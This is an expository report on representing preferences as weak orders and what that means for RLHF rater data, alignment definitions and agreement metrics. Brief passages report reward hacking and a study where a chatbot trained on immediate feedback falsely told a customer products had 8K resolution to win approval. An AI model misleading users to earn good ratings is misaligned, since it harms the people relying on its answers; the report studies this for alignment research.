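# Representing human values as weak orderings of outcomes

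## Weak orders, and how people's comparisons of AI outputs are recorded

A weak order is a ranking from best to worst that allows ties, like the finishing order of a horse race. Weak orders are economists' standard description of what a person prefers, and researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, have largely adopted it. They sometimes state the assumption explicitly as axioms, but more often it is implicit in a training procedure. For example, a company shows people two answers from a chatbot, asks which is better, and trains the chatbot on the replies as if each one came from a ranking the person already had.

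The things being ranked are called outcomes. An outcome can be an AI system's output or something that happens in the world because of that output. A person may well rank the two differently, since a flattering answer can be pleasant to read but bad to act on. The outcomes here are a chatbot's answers to a single prompt (the text a user types in).

### Four answers to one prompt

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, illustrate their tutorial with a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. Suppose a language model gives that student four answers. Answer A drafts a polite reply that apologises, mentions unexpected challenges and promises a new date. B tells the student to apologise and explain, but offers no draft. C suggests going to see the professor instead. D advises saying "I was busy" and leaving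 the professor to deal with it. (A and D follow the tutorial; B and C are additions.) A person who reads all four finds A the best and D the worst, and thinks B and C equally good. In symbols, her ranking is

A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D.

Everything in that line can be defined with one relation, x ≽ y, which means "x is at least as good as y". Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Indifference, x ~ y, means that both hold. So A ≻ B because she finds A at least as good as B and would deny the reverse, while B ~ C because she finds each at least as good as the other.

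The relation ≽ is a weak order if it has two properties:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both). Taking x and y to be the same outcome, this also makes every outcome at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, illustrate completeness and transitivity with a form that lists every pair of outcomes and offers three boxes for each: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard them as equally desirable. If the outcomes are four AI answers, the form has six pairs and can be filled in 3⁶ = 729 ways. Completeness requires a tick in every row. Transitivity is far more demanding, because someone who ticks "A over B" and "B and C equal" must also tick "A over C". Only 75 of the 729 completed forms are transitive.

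Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, lists replies that the form does not allow: that two things are incomparable, that one has no opinion, that it depends on the circumstances, and that one loves x and hates y. The last reply expresses strength of feeling, which a weak order does not record. Our reader's weak order would be the same if she thought A superb and the other three almost equally poor. Rubinstein also requires that the reply not depend on which outcome the question mentions first. This condition is easy to miss in the ≽ notation, which does not show the order of presentation.

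Her ranking has a simpler description too, as a list of groups: {A}, then {B, C}, then {D}. Every weak order on a finite set is a list like this, and every such list is a weak order. The reason is that indifference inherits transitivity from ≽. If x ~ y and y ~ z, one can chain the comparisons in both directions and get x ~ z, so "tied with" sorts the outcomes into separate groups, with no outcome in two of them. Now suppose one member of a group beats one member of another. Then every member of the winning group beats every member of the losing one, because tied outcomes can stand in for each other in any comparison. The groups therefore line up from best to worst with no ties among them. In the other direction, take any line of groups and declare x ≽ y whenever x's group is not below y's. Completeness and transitivity follow at once. (Number the groups from the bottom up and the numbers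 form a utility function, an assignment of numbers that reproduces the order.)

### Starting from strict preference

Many sources, particularly in mathematical psychology, begin with ≻ instead of ≽ and define a weak order as a relation that is asymmetric and negatively transitive. Asymmetry means that x ≻ y and y ≻ x never hold together. Negative transitivity means that if x ≻ y, then any third outcome z satisfies x ≻ z or z ≻ y, or both. If x and y are points at different heights, with x above y, then any third point z must be below x or above y. The name comes from the contrapositive: if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y.

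To get from this definition to the earlier one, let x ≽ y mean that y ≻ x does not hold. Asymmetry then gives completeness, since at least one of x ≻ y and y ≻ x must fail. *Problem Set 1*, a sheet of solutions to Rubinstein's exercises, proves transitivity by contradiction. Suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z hold but x ≽ z fails, which means z ≻ x. Negative transitivity, with y as the third outcome, gives z ≻ y or y ≻ x. But z ≻ y contradicts y ≽ z, and y ≻ x contradicts x ≽ y.

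The translation is mathematically sound, but it treats every absence of strict preference as a tie, and people can lack a strict preference for other reasons. A list of strict preferences reveals only some of these cases. Suppose our reader is sure that A ≻ D but cannot compare B with anything else. Then neither A ≻ B nor B ≻ D holds, so negative transitivity fails and her preferences are correctly ruled out as a weak order. Suppose instead that she ranks B and C below A and above D but cannot compare them with each other. Her strict preferences are then the same as those of someone who finds B and C equal, so they satisfy the definition of a weak order even though she has not judged B and C equal.

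Differences in notation can also mislead readers. In *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) write i R j when the person prefers j to i, and they reserve "weak order" for the strict relation. Zeng and colleagues use the strict sign ≻ in their completeness axiom. Taken literally, the axiom requires one of any two answers to be strictly better, which rules out ties and cannot hold when an answer is compared with itself. This may just be loose notation, but a reader who takes the axioms from that tutorial will end up with linear orders. From here on, this report uses ≽ as the basic relation, with the better outcome on the left.

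### Linear orders, partial orders and preorders

A linear order is a weak order without ties between different outcomes. A preorder is transitive, and every outcome in it is at least as good as itself, but it need not be complete. Two outcomes can therefore be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. A partial order is a preorder without ties between different outcomes. A weak order is a complete preorder. Order theorists often call it a total preorder, while economists mostly call it a "preference relation".

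| Relation | Ties | Incomparable pairs | An example on the four answers | Number on 3 items | Number on 4 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear order | no | no | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D | 6 | 24 |
| Weak order | yes | no | A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D | 13 | 75 |
| Partial order | no | yes | A above B and C, both of them above D, B and C incomparable | 19 | 219 |
| Preorder | yes | yes | A ~ B, both above D, C incomparable to all three | 29 | 355 |

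The semiorder is another related ordering, in which differences below a fixed threshold do not count as preferences, so indifference need not be transitive.

Of the 75 weak orders on four items, one ties all four, 14 place them on two levels, 36 place them on three (for example, A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D), and 24 have no ties, which makes them linear orders. Davis-Stober and colleagues give 541 weak orders on five items, of which 120 are linear. A method that allows only linear orders therefore rules out in advance 51 of the 75 possible rankings of four answers and 421 of the 541 rankings of five. These counts don't show how often people hold rankings with ties, but it would be odd to treat ties as a marginal case.

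### How raters' choices reach the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main procedure by which developers train language models on comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. First, the developer trains a model to follow instructions. Second, the model produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater (or "annotator") reads them side by side and picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer to a prompt a numerical score. Fitting pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Third, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with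 a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. If a rater picks A over D for the student's prompt, that pick is one record among many thousands, and it moves A's score up relative to D's.

One variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. RLHF is also no longer the only training that follows a model's initial training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer. He says RLHF mostly contributes style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. These have no answer key, so the developer must rely almost entirely on the raters' rankings.

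Some raters rank several answers at once. Developers often break the ranking into pairs, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes. For example, A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D becomes five strict comparisons (A over each of the others, B over D, and C over D) and one tie, between B and C. Whether and how the tie is recorded depends on the form the rater fills in.

For a long time, most forms did not let people record a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reported that annotation guidelines typically excluded ties, and that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed. On a forced-choice form, our reader has to pick B or C, so her record looks the same as that of a person with a linear order. Some newer forms allow ties. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose on a five-point scale from "A much better"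 to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Such a scale also records some of the intensity that a bare choice between two answers may hide, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A weak order can represent the ties but not the intensity.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators four labels: A, B, "Tie", and "Both bad / cannot judge". Unlike most forms, this separates a tie from an inability to judge, but the fourth label still covers different situations. Two wrong answers could get it whether they were equally bad or one was clearly worse. The instructions for this audit also told annotators to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency and politeness only when the answers were otherwise tied. Economists call such a rule lexicographic, and it yields a weak order if applied consistently. But that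 order at least partly reflects the priorities of whoever wrote the instructions, and an annotator who cares more about politeness than the rule permits has no way to show it.

### From choices to values

Developers and researchers commonly describe a model trained on people's choices between answers as aligned with human values. This description assumes that the person choosing has a ranking of the answers, that her choices reveal it, and that the ranking expresses what she values. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and we can't tell from a single recorded choice whether they hold.

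The claim people are least likely to notice making is that a ranking exists. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe what they take to be RLHF's implicit theory of measurement, in which each person has a preference about the outputs, the annotation task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. Assuming that such preferences exist is weaker than assuming a weak order, because preferences about separate pairs need not combine into a single ranking. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the theory a reasonable approximation when raters agree on what they are evaluating, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. A against D is plausibly one of them, but a rater comparing B with C may have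 had no view until asked for one.

Even when a rater does have a ranking, her choices can fail to reflect it, most obviously when she is indifferent and the form makes her pick. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of how consistently people repeat their choices. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "slightly better" were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had said "much better". When a rater reverses a choice, her ranking may have changed, she may have been close to indifferent and leaned a different way each day, or she may never have had a ranking. With only ten participants, I would not read the figure as an estimate for RLHF data in general.

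Even a perfectly consistent ranking may not express what the person values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that developers substitute preferences for values, and lists among the approach's core assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values. The late assignment example shows how easily this substitution happens. Zeng and colleagues remark that the polite draft clearly aligns with the human values of politeness and professionalism, but the label in the dataset records only that somebody preferred it. In the draft, the student also cites unexpected challenges. If the student had in fact forgotten the assignment, a rater who cares a good deal about honesty might still pick the draft because it reads well and is ready to send, and her ranking of the four answers would still be complete and transitive.

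## Alignment defined as agreement between two orders

An AI system can also rank outcomes. A reward model ranks answers by their scores, and a system that regularly picks one action over another behaves as if it ranked them. This suggests defining an AI as aligned with a person when its order agrees with hers. The hard part is defining agreement when either order may contain ties.

In 2018 Worley, a writer on AI alignment, tried to state the definition formally. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the attempt in a long collection of proposed definitions. Worley first considered giving the AI the same utility function as humanity, and rejected this for two reasons. Humanity may not have consistent preferences, and an AI will probably have preferences about things to which people are indifferent, such as details of its own implementation. So he looked for an order compatible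 with the human one. Write ≽ₕ for the human's relation and ≽ₘ for the machine's, with U for their utility functions. With the better outcome on the left, his first two statements are:

- Statement 1: for all x and y, if Uₕ(x) ≥ Uₕ(y), then Uₘ(x) ≥ Uₘ(y).
- Statement 2: for all x and y, if x ≽ₕ y, then x ≽ₘ y.

Worley added Statement 2 because he doubted that people have utility functions. He calls its relation a "weak preference ordering", meaning an ordering by "at least as good as". He says that he does not mean a weak order, and he assumes neither completeness nor transitivity. Yampolskiy's phrase for it, "weak ordering preferences", is easily misread as meaning a weak order. If both relations are weak orders on a finite set, the two statements are equivalent.

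### What the formula does with ties

The rater whose order on the four answers is A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D is indifferent between B and C, so B ≽ₕ C and C ≽ₕ B both hold. Statement 2 then implies B ≽ₘ C and C ≽ₘ B, so the AI must also be indifferent between them. She strictly prefers A to D, but Statement 2 implies only A ≽ₘ D, so the AI may tie them. An AI that ties all four answers therefore counts as fully aligned, and it could advise the student to say "I was busy" without going against its own order.

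Worley explains that he wants the AI to prefer x to y whenever the human does, and to be free to go either way where the human has no preference. His formula instead constrains the AI where the human has no preference and leaves it free where the human has one. This looks like a slip in the formalisation. His later versions add conditions on what the human and the AI know about each other, but they keep the same if-then form and so the same fault.

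The repair comes straight from his explanation. Permission to go either way on ties imposes no condition, and the ban on reversals follows from the first requirement, because an AI that strictly prefers y to x cannot also strictly prefer x to y. What remains is:

if x ≻ₕ y, then x ≻ₘ y.

For complete relations, this is Statement 2 with the human and the machine swapped. (If x ≽ₘ y, then y ≻ₘ x fails, so y ≻ₕ x fails too, and completeness gives x ≽ₕ y.) Of the 75 weak orders on the four answers, four satisfy Statement 2: the rater's own and the three formed by merging neighbouring groups in it, including the one that ties everything. Three satisfy the repaired condition. They all put A first and D last, and differ only in whether B is above, tied with or below C.

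An AI that meets the repaired condition and picks the top of its order always picks something the rater would also put at the top. If she ranked anything strictly above its choice, the AI would have to do so as well. The same holds for any shorter list of outcomes. (If her strict preferences run in a circle, no weak order can meet the condition.)

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where reward functions rank a system's policies, or rules for acting, by expected reward. One reward function is a "simplification" of another if it only turns strict preferences into ties, and a "refinement" if it only breaks ties. Statement 1 allows the AI's reward to be a simplification of the human's, while the repaired condition allows it to be a refinement. They also define a looser relation, "unhackable", which forbids only outright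 reversals. A constant reward function, which describes the indifferent AI, is unhackable with respect to every other reward function, and Skalse and colleagues call this case trivial.

### Counting the pairs that agree

No trained reward model is likely to meet either condition on every pair of answers, so developers usually measure how often the orders agree. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines agreement for a prompt and two answers drawn at random from a reference collection in which one answer is marked as preferred. Agreement is the probability that the model gives the preferred answer a strictly higher score. Li also uses a centred version, twice the agreement minus one, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random guessing. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that, over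 all the pairs in a list without ties, the centred version is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that dates from 1938.

With ties, there are several ways to count. Li's measure has no place for pairs on which the person is indifferent, and it treats a tie in the model's scores as a disagreement. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, take the share of all pairs that are either ranked correctly or correctly tied. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, charge half an error when one order has a tie and the other does not. Here are the results for four possible AI orders, where the human order is A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D:

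| AI's order | Statement 2 | Repaired condition | Li | Deutsch and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D | met | met | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D | not met | met | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| A ~ B ~ C ~ D | met | not met | 0% | 17% | 58% |
| D ≻ A ≻ B ~ C | not met | not met | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The measures also differ on which of the last two AIs is worse. Li's count puts the indifferent AI below the one that ranks the worst answer first. It gives the indifferent AI a centred score of −1, which Li interprets as a systematic preference for the rejected answers, but an indifferent AI has no such preference. Half credit seems more accurate, since an AI that chooses at random between two tied answers will be right about half the time.

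Whether to penalise a scorer for breaking a tie depends on the use. Deutsch and colleagues assessed programs that score machine translations. In their English–German data, 53% of pairs had tied expert scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error, and a program that finds a difference between two flawless translations has made a mistake. But a chatbot that has to give one answer makes no mistake by picking B over C for a user who likes them equally. Ties also make gaming possible, because several versions of tau are undefined when a scorer ties everything in a group, and such groups drop out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues raised one program's average correlation considerably by rounding its scores into a few buckets, partly because this removed difficult groups.

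The figure also depends on which pairs go into it. Li tested eight small Qwen2.5 language models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a public collection of preferred and rejected answers. Each answer's score was the average log-probability the model gave to its tokens (words or pieces of words). Agreement rose from 61.5% for the smallest model without instruction training to 77.1% for the largest model with it. It was higher on pairs about code than on pairs about safety and refusals, so a different mix of pairs would have produced a different overall figure for the same model. A larger sample would not remove this dependence. Li calculates that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate agreement to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, but the estimate applies only to the kind of pairs sampled. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers produced by the model being trained. *What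 Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark's ready-made pairs may be misleading if those answers differ from the ones in the benchmark.

Agreement doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. Li's margin statistic does, because it averages the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. It distinguishes small differences from large ones, but it no longer compares only two orders, since multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing the ranking. In Li's tests, putting the prompts into chat format raised the largest instruction-trained model's margin from 0.35 to 0.69, but raised its agreement only from 77.1% to 77.8%.

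### High agreement and the worst choice

Suppose a person ranks 100 outcomes without ties. An AI has the same ranking, except that her worst outcome is at the top. Of the 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of outcomes, the two rankings disagree on the 99 that include that outcome and agree on the other 4,851, or 98%. But if the AI chooses its top-ranked outcome, it chooses the one she ranks last. With n outcomes, the share of pairs on which they disagree is 2/n, so the same error on a list of 1,000 leaves agreement at 99.8%.

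Two orders can also disagree on most pairs and still lead to the same choice. If the AI keeps her best outcome on top but reverses the other 99, the orders agree on only 99 pairs, or 2%, yet the AI still chooses her best outcome.

The misplaced outcome does more damage when the AI searches more widely. Developers often use "best-of-N" selection, in which a model generates N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the AI in the first example chooses from four of the 100 outcomes, drawn at random, it picks the worst outcome 4% of the time and the best of the four otherwise. With 50 candidates, it picks the worst half the time. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that when pairwise error is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, the chance of beating a typical answer from the same model. If N is too large, it can select poor answers that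 score highly. They also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in expected reward. This is because counting pairs doesn't measure how much worse the wrongly ranked answer is.

In practice, reward models are much better at ranking pairs of answers than at finding the best answer. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models across diverse preferences, a leading model ranked about 70% of pairs correctly, but even the strongest found the best of four answers only about 49% of the time. This gap is unsurprising because a model has to get three comparisons right to find the best of four. If its errors were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would let it do so only 34% of the time.

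For a single choice, the comparison that matters is between the chosen outcome and the truly best one. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) proves that a bound on the error in the estimated difference between these two also bounds the loss from choosing the top-scored candidate. However, nobody knows in advance which pair this will be. Another approach gives more weight to harmful errors. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), "harm-aware" versions of ranking accuracy were typically better than plain accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the better language model, although the paper still calls robust evaluation an open challenge.

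### Which outcomes are in the order

All these measures compare two orders on one fixed set, and agreement on one set may not hold on another. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but her cleaning robot is rewarded only for the attic. If the robot can clean just one room, she is indifferent among the three, and the robot's reward only breaks her ties. If it can clean any combination of rooms, she prefers the bedroom and kitchen together to the attic alone, but the robot gets more reward for the attic.

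Letting the AI randomise has a similar effect. Suppose the rater values A at 3, B and C at 1, and D at 0, and the AI's scores are the same except for 1.1 on B. These scores meet the repaired condition on the four answers. Now add a gamble that gives C with 99% probability and A with 1%. Its expected value is 1.02 for both the rater and the AI, so the rater prefers the gamble to B, while the AI prefers B. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all policies, including randomised ones, two reward functions avoid every such reversal only if they order the policies identically or one of them is trivial. For any finite set of policies, there are always other pairs of reward functions that avoid such reversals.

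For RLHF, the important difference is between outputs and their consequences, because raters rank outputs but often care about what happens afterwards, which they have to guess. A rater who puts the polite draft first may be assuming that the professor will accept it. If the professor asks what the unexpected challenges were, the student might have done better to go and see her. Suppose each output x leads to a consequence f(x). An order on consequences then gives an order on outputs, with x at least as good as y whenever f(x) is at least as good as f(y). A rater who doesn't know f has to use a prediction, g(x), and her order can be wrong wherever g is. She bases g partly on the AI's answer, so training on her choices can reward answers that make her too optimistic about their consequences.

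Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. They trained one version on feedback that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and another on feedback given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. In one example, the first version told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution. None did, and the second version said so. The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned half to each version. Participants talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again.

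| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility of the decision (−1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for none, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row is practically a tie, because a difference of 0.05 is far too small to count with 100 people in each group. So people could barely tell the two chatbots apart by their conversation but strongly preferred one once they knew the results, which is not the same as reversing a clear preference. Each participant used only one version, so the table compares group averages, not two rankings by the same person.

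## Completeness, or whether any two outcomes can be ranked

Every measure of agreement between a person's order and another order assumes that the person has one. Completeness is probably the most disputed part of that assumption. It requires the person to rank one outcome above the other, or rank them equally, for every pair of outcomes, however different the two are and however little the person has thought about them.

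Take answers B and C to the student's prompt. B advises apologising and explaining, and C suggests going to see the professor. A rater who won't call either one better could mean any of these:

- "They are equally good."
- "I can't compare them."
- "I don't know which is better."

If a rater ranks neither of two answers above the other, a weak order can only record them as equally good. If she can't compare them, completeness fails. If she doesn't know which is better, she may still have a complete ranking that more thought or information would bring out, in which case only the record of her preferences is incomplete. Terzopoulou and Endriss, who study voting, draw this distinction in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*. It matters because a statistician can try to estimate an unreported ranking only if the rater has one.

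### The small-improvement argument

To check whether "neither is better" means a tie, one can improve one answer slightly and ask again. Let C⁺ be answer C with the professor's office hours added. Suppose the rater's judgements are:

1. She prefers neither B nor C.
2. She prefers C⁺ to C.
3. She does not prefer C⁺ to B.

In a weak order, anything preferred to one of two tied outcomes is also preferred to the other. So if B and C were tied, her preference for C⁺ over C would imply C⁺ ≻ B, which she denies. B and C are therefore not tied, and no weak order fits all three judgements.

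Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, trace versions of this argument about preferences to the 1950s. In the best-known example, the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined in 1986 a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

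Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable, and that reason permits either choice. He also thought that some relationships depend on refusing certain comparisons. In his view, someone who is indignant at an offer of money to leave a spouse for a month is treating companionship and money as incomparable, not ranking companionship higher, and a person who doesn't treat them as incomparable is incapable of that kind of companionship. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that incomparability then seems to depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

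Chang herself thinks the careers are comparable by a fourth relation, parity. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she questions the assumption that two things are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to a sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang finds it implausible that one small step up the line could make two artists incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. A critic can reject the premise about small steps. But even if Chang is right, a ranking that includes parity is not a weak order, because when two outcomes are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other.

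The philosopher John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness. "Better" has borderline cases, so it may be indeterminate whether C⁺ is better than B, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Completeness then survives in a weakened form. Each acceptable way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, but no single ranking is the correct one. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incomparability. His proof relies on a principle that has attracted many counterexamples, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* presents a model that allows both vagueness and incomparability.

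The rater may also have no preference because she doesn't know enough about the student's situation, or because her judgement is too coarse to register a small difference between two very unlike answers. The second explanation is partly testable. If she fails to notice only differences below a fixed threshold, then two successive improvements to C, each large enough for her to notice, must make her prefer it to B. If she still has no preference after five such improvements, a fixed threshold can't be the reason.

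A person's preferences can also be complete even when the values behind them are incomplete. According to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, X is better than Y if reason requires everyone to prefer X, and the two are on a par if reason permits preferring either. If X and Y are on a par, one rater may prefer X and another Y, each with a complete ranking, and neither is mistaken.

### Aumann's utility theory without completeness

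In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann called completeness the most questionable of the axioms of utility theory. He thought all the axioms describe real people inaccurately, but he found this one also hard to accept as a standard of rationality. He mentions choices so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and choices so complex that she would rather not decide. In another example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the gamble if the chances are reversed. She may be unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would switch, and Aumann asks whether rationality requires her to.

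Her two preferences imply that she likes tea better than coffee. If coffee is worth 0 and tea is worth 1, the gambles are worth 0.25 and 0.75, and the cocoa can have any value in between. An even gamble on tea or coffee is worth 0.5, so she would prefer it to the cocoa if the cocoa were worth 0.4, but not if the cocoa were worth 0.6. Both values for the cocoa are consistent with everything she has said.

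Aumann showed that much of utility theory still holds without completeness. There can still be a utility function u that values gambles by their expected utility, and if x ≻ y then u(x) > u(y). But the reverse no longer follows, since u can give one outcome a higher number than another even when the person can't compare them. This is the repaired condition for alignment from the previous section, applied to a person who can't compare some outcomes. An AI that maximises u never picks something she considers worse than another available option, but u doesn't show which pairs of outcomes she has a preference between.

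(One of the theorems was false as stated. Aumann (1964) published a correction, which restores it under stronger assumptions.)

*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) keeps all the candidate numbers by representing an incomplete preference with a set of utility functions, where x ≽ y only when every function in the set gives x at least as much as y. For the cocoa drinker, the set would include functions that put cocoa at 0.4 and at 0.6. The first ranks cocoa below the even gamble and the second ranks it above, so the set leaves the two unranked, as she does. Broome's many ways of making "better" precise could have the same mathematical form, although he would interpret the conflicting rankings as vagueness.

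### Arguments for completeness

One argument for completeness is that people have to choose anyway, but a person can pick an option without preferring it. A student with four possible replies will send one of them or do nothing, and whatever she does seems to reveal a ranking. If "x ≽ y" means only "she would pick x when offered x and y", completeness is close to a truism. The economist Amartya Sen, however, distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that no other option is better than. Someone choosing between B and C who can't compare them can't satisfy the first rule, but the second lets her pick either.

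Some philosophers argue that the meaning of any comparative, such as "taller" or "better", guarantees that any two things can be ranked by it, so one of any two outcomes must be at least as good as the other. Even if they are right about "better", a person may neither prefer one outcome to the other nor be indifferent between them, so the argument doesn't show that her preferences are complete.

The argument most relevant to behaviour concerns sequences of choices. Suppose a musician can't compare her career with a legal one, so nothing forbids her to switch to law. Later she is offered a musical career slightly worse than her original one. She can't compare that with law either, so she may switch again, and she ends up with a worse career than she started with. If she then pays to return to her original career, she has the career she started with and less money.

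However, her preferences permit these switches without requiring them. A person whose strict preferences run in a circle is worse off, because she wants to make each swap. The musician can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. Chang offers a reason to do this. When a person commits herself to one of two options on a par, she creates new reasons to stick with it. Broome sees nothing irrational in ending up worse off if the person has since repudiated her earlier choice, but he would be puzzled by someone who endorsed both choices at once.

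Anyone who follows the rule acts as if she had a complete ranking within a single sequence of choices, as a defender of completeness can reply, but not necessarily across different sequences. Suppose she gives up an excellent musical career for an ordinary legal one. The rule then has her turn down an ordinary musical career. If she had instead given up an excellent legal career for the ordinary musical one, the rule would have her turn down the ordinary legal career. She avoids the loss both times, but she keeps the ordinary legal career over the ordinary musical one in the first case and does the reverse in the second. No single weak order produces both sequences of choices. So avoiding dominated sequences doesn't require completeness, though it does require her to remember what she turned down.

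Gaps also make risky choices awkward. The philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) devised a case that works with the student's answers. Let B⁺ be a slightly improved B, and suppose a coin decides which answer the student gets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | C⁺ | B⁺ |
| Gamble 2 | B | C |

Gamble 1 is sure to deliver an improved answer, which looks like a good reason to take it. But however the coin lands, its result is not better than gamble 2's, because slightly improving B or C doesn't make it better than the other. Hare recommends gamble 1. The approach of Dubra and colleagues also ranks it higher, since every utility function in the set gives gamble 1 at least as much expected utility as gamble 2, and some give it more. Anyone who accepts this ranking has to give up the idea that one gamble can be better than another only if it gives a better result in at least one case.

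### What the rating form decides in advance

A forced-choice form requires a rater to choose between every two outcomes she sees, even if she can't compare them, so the data can't show that her preferences are complete. A reward model trained on these data also ranks pairs that nobody rated, because it gives each outcome a single number and any two numbers can be ranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists completeness among the assumptions that come with reward and utility functions. The alternatives it suggests include giving each outcome several numbers, or a range, instead of a single score.

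Other forms let more of the rater's view through. This is what a rater who takes the options literally would enter for B and C:

| Her view of B and C | Forced choice | With a "tie" option | With "tie" and "cannot compare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | B or C | tie | tie |
| Not comparable | B or C | B, C or tie | cannot compare |
| Doesn't know | B or C | B, C or tie | any of the four |

Offering only a tie option can mislead the developer if raters also use it for pairs they can't compare. The developer would read the tie as evidence that B and C deserve equal scores. If other raters confirm that C⁺ is better than C, the reward model should then score C⁺ above B, which the rater in the small-improvement argument denies. A "cannot compare" reply gives the developer no reason to equalise the scores. But a rater might choose it because she is tired, so the number of such replies doesn't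 measure incomparability directly. Separating ignorance from incomparability would also require a "don't know" option. A researcher could test how much these options change the data by giving similar groups of raters the same pairs on forms with different options.

Letting people skip pairs also raises the question of how much each judgment should count. A rater who judges three pairs could get the same weight per pair as one who judges thirty, or a greater weight. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that if the aggregation rule satisfies a restricted form of majority rule, the weight per pair can't depend on how many pairs a person judged.

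Forced choices can still suggest that some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose raters split evenly between B and C but pick C⁺, an improved version of C, over C 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the even split means that B and C have equal scores, so raters should also pick C⁺ over B 95% of the time. If they pick C⁺ over B only half the time, no set of scores fits all three results. That wouldn't prove incomparability, though, because two versions of the same answer may be easier to compare than two different answers.

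### Armstrong's way of filling the gaps

If a person's preferences have gaps, a developer who wants a utility function has to fill them. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, worked on this problem in a series of posts in 2019, starting from partial preferences. *Simple and composite partial preferences* describes these as preferences within a person's mental model, such as "this painting is better than that one". Armstrong's outcomes are whole worlds, which are consequences rather than AI outputs, but his arithmetic works for any outcomes.

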